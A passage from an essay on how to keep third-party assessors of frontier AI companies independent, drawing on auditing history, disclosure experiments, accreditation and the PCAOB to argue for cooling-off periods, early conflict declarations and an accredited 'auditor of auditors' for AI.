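The usual defence of such ties is that the field is small and needs people from the developers. This is a stronger argument against a broad ban than against a narrow one. Suppose there are 300 specialists, and 90 of them worked for a frontier developer in the past two years, 15 at each of six companies. Barring all 90 from all assessments would remove 30% of the workforce. Barring them only from assessing their former employers would remove 5% of the workforce from any one assessment, but it would let recent OpenAI employees assess OpenAI's rivals.

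The shortage of assessors is a poor reason to let someone assess a company while discussing a job there, because that person could stay in the field and work on another project until the talks end.

Brundage and colleagues look for compromises between a ban and no rule. They want cooling-off periods and mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. An organisation that lacks some expertise could subcontract part of the work or join a consortium, so that an assessor without ties leads the audit while a specialist with ties handles a narrow technical question. The heart associations' rule could similarly let a former Anthropic engineer explain how the company trains its models while leaving the verdict to colleagues.

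Stricter rules can also improve a profession while shrinking it. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing companies listed in the US after Sarbanes-Oxley, and that they tended to do worse work than the auditors that replaced them. AI has far fewer assessors to lose, so regulators would have to phase in strict rules as the field grows.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

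Most of these compromises rely on disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether disclosure helps. Participants estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers examined the jars more closely and suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was high.

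Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when their incentive was secret and about $24 when participants knew about it. Participants who knew discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their estimates were less accurate, and they earned less money, than participants who didn't know about the conflict.

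Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected participants to discount what they said. They may also have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. Neither motive requires much malice, and an assessor of AI companies that has declared a conflict could feel that it has done its duty.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can put pressure on the person who is told about it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but were sometimes more likely to follow the advice, partly because refusing it seemed like an accusation. The effect weakened when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. Readers of a published AI assessment are unlikely to feel much of this pressure, but a board member who meets the auditor in person might.

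Readers who see a disclosure must still decide how much to discount a finding. Someone who learns that an evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic cannot tell whether "twice as fast" should be 1.5 times or 2.5 times. Many people never see the disclosure. An AP story (2026), for example, attributed the finding to "an independent monitoring group".

Disclosure works better when it leads people to avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and more of them declined when they would have to disclose it. This is an argument for having AI assessors declare ties before the work starts, to someone who can still replace them, rather than in the finished report.

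### Accreditation and repeat checks

Someone has to check that assessors follow their own rules. Accreditation bodies do this by examining assessors' methods, staff and handling of conflicts, usually before the assessors start work and then every few years. Governments and customers already rely on accreditation for laboratories that test food, medicines and electrical goods. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities.

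Accreditation shows that an assessor can do good work, but it doesn't check any particular report. Assessors also usually pay the accreditor, so an accreditor that wants their business may be reluctant to fail them. Repeating a sample of assessments, as the engineers did in Gujarat, is a more direct test of what assessors reported.

Large American accounting firms once reviewed each other's work under a system of peer review, and Deloitte gave Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean report around the time that Enron collapsed. Firms that expect their rivals to review them have a reason to be lenient in return. A handful of AI assessors that know one another well would probably be at least as lenient.

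### The accounting oversight board

Sarbanes-Oxley replaced peer review for auditors of listed companies with a permanent inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board, a non-profit corporation supervised by the SEC, registers audit firms, writes auditing standards and can fine or bar firms that break them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its five members may not share in an accounting firm's profits, and a chair who is an accountant must have been out of practice for at least five years.

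The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies and brokers. Those companies and brokers pay for almost all of its work through a yearly fee that rises with their size, while the audit firms pay very little. Thousands of companies share the cost, and none can withhold its fee over an inspection it dislikes. Congress doesn't vote on the PCAOB's budget, but the SEC must approve it.

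In 39% of the audits the inspectors reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. For the four largest American firms, the share fell from 26% to 20%. These figures overstate how common bad audits are, because inspectors pick many of the riskier audits and a poorly supported opinion may still be correct. The board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

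Some evidence suggests that inspections improve audits. Certain foreign governments barred the board's inspectors, so Lamoreaux (2016) could compare auditors that could be inspected with auditors that could not. Auditors that could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The two groups worked in different countries, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

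KPMG hired several of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, which gave the firm a chance to correct its files first. According to the SEC, one of the people who leaked this information was a board employee looking for a job at KPMG. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is less independent of politicians than its funding suggests. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be able to remove board members at will, and the SEC has replaced the chair under presidents of both parties. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted, as part of a budget bill, to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC. Supporters argued that the two bodies duplicated each other's work. The board survived because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the measure did not belong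 in that kind of bill.

The board's chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025 after the SEC's new chair asked her to resign. The SEC approved a 2026 budget for the board of about $362 million, roughly 9% less than the year before. In January 2026 it named Demetrios Logothetis, a former partner at the accounting firm EY, as chair, along with three other new members. His long experience at EY should help him understand auditors, but it is also the kind of background that rules on waiting periods are meant to address.

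Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an assessor's accreditation. It would need a different set of payers from the PCAOB. Even a body a tenth the PCAOB's size would cost about $36 million a year. If the six companies in the White House accord split that equally, each would pay $6 million, a sixth of the body's income, so the law would have to make the payments compulsory. And if a minister could replace the body's head at will, it would face the same kind of pressure as CAISSI.

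A new public body would take years to set up. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent studies of audit quality and publish the results. A university team could, for example, repeat part of METR's analysis of Anthropic, but it would need Anthropic's permission to see the redacted evidence.
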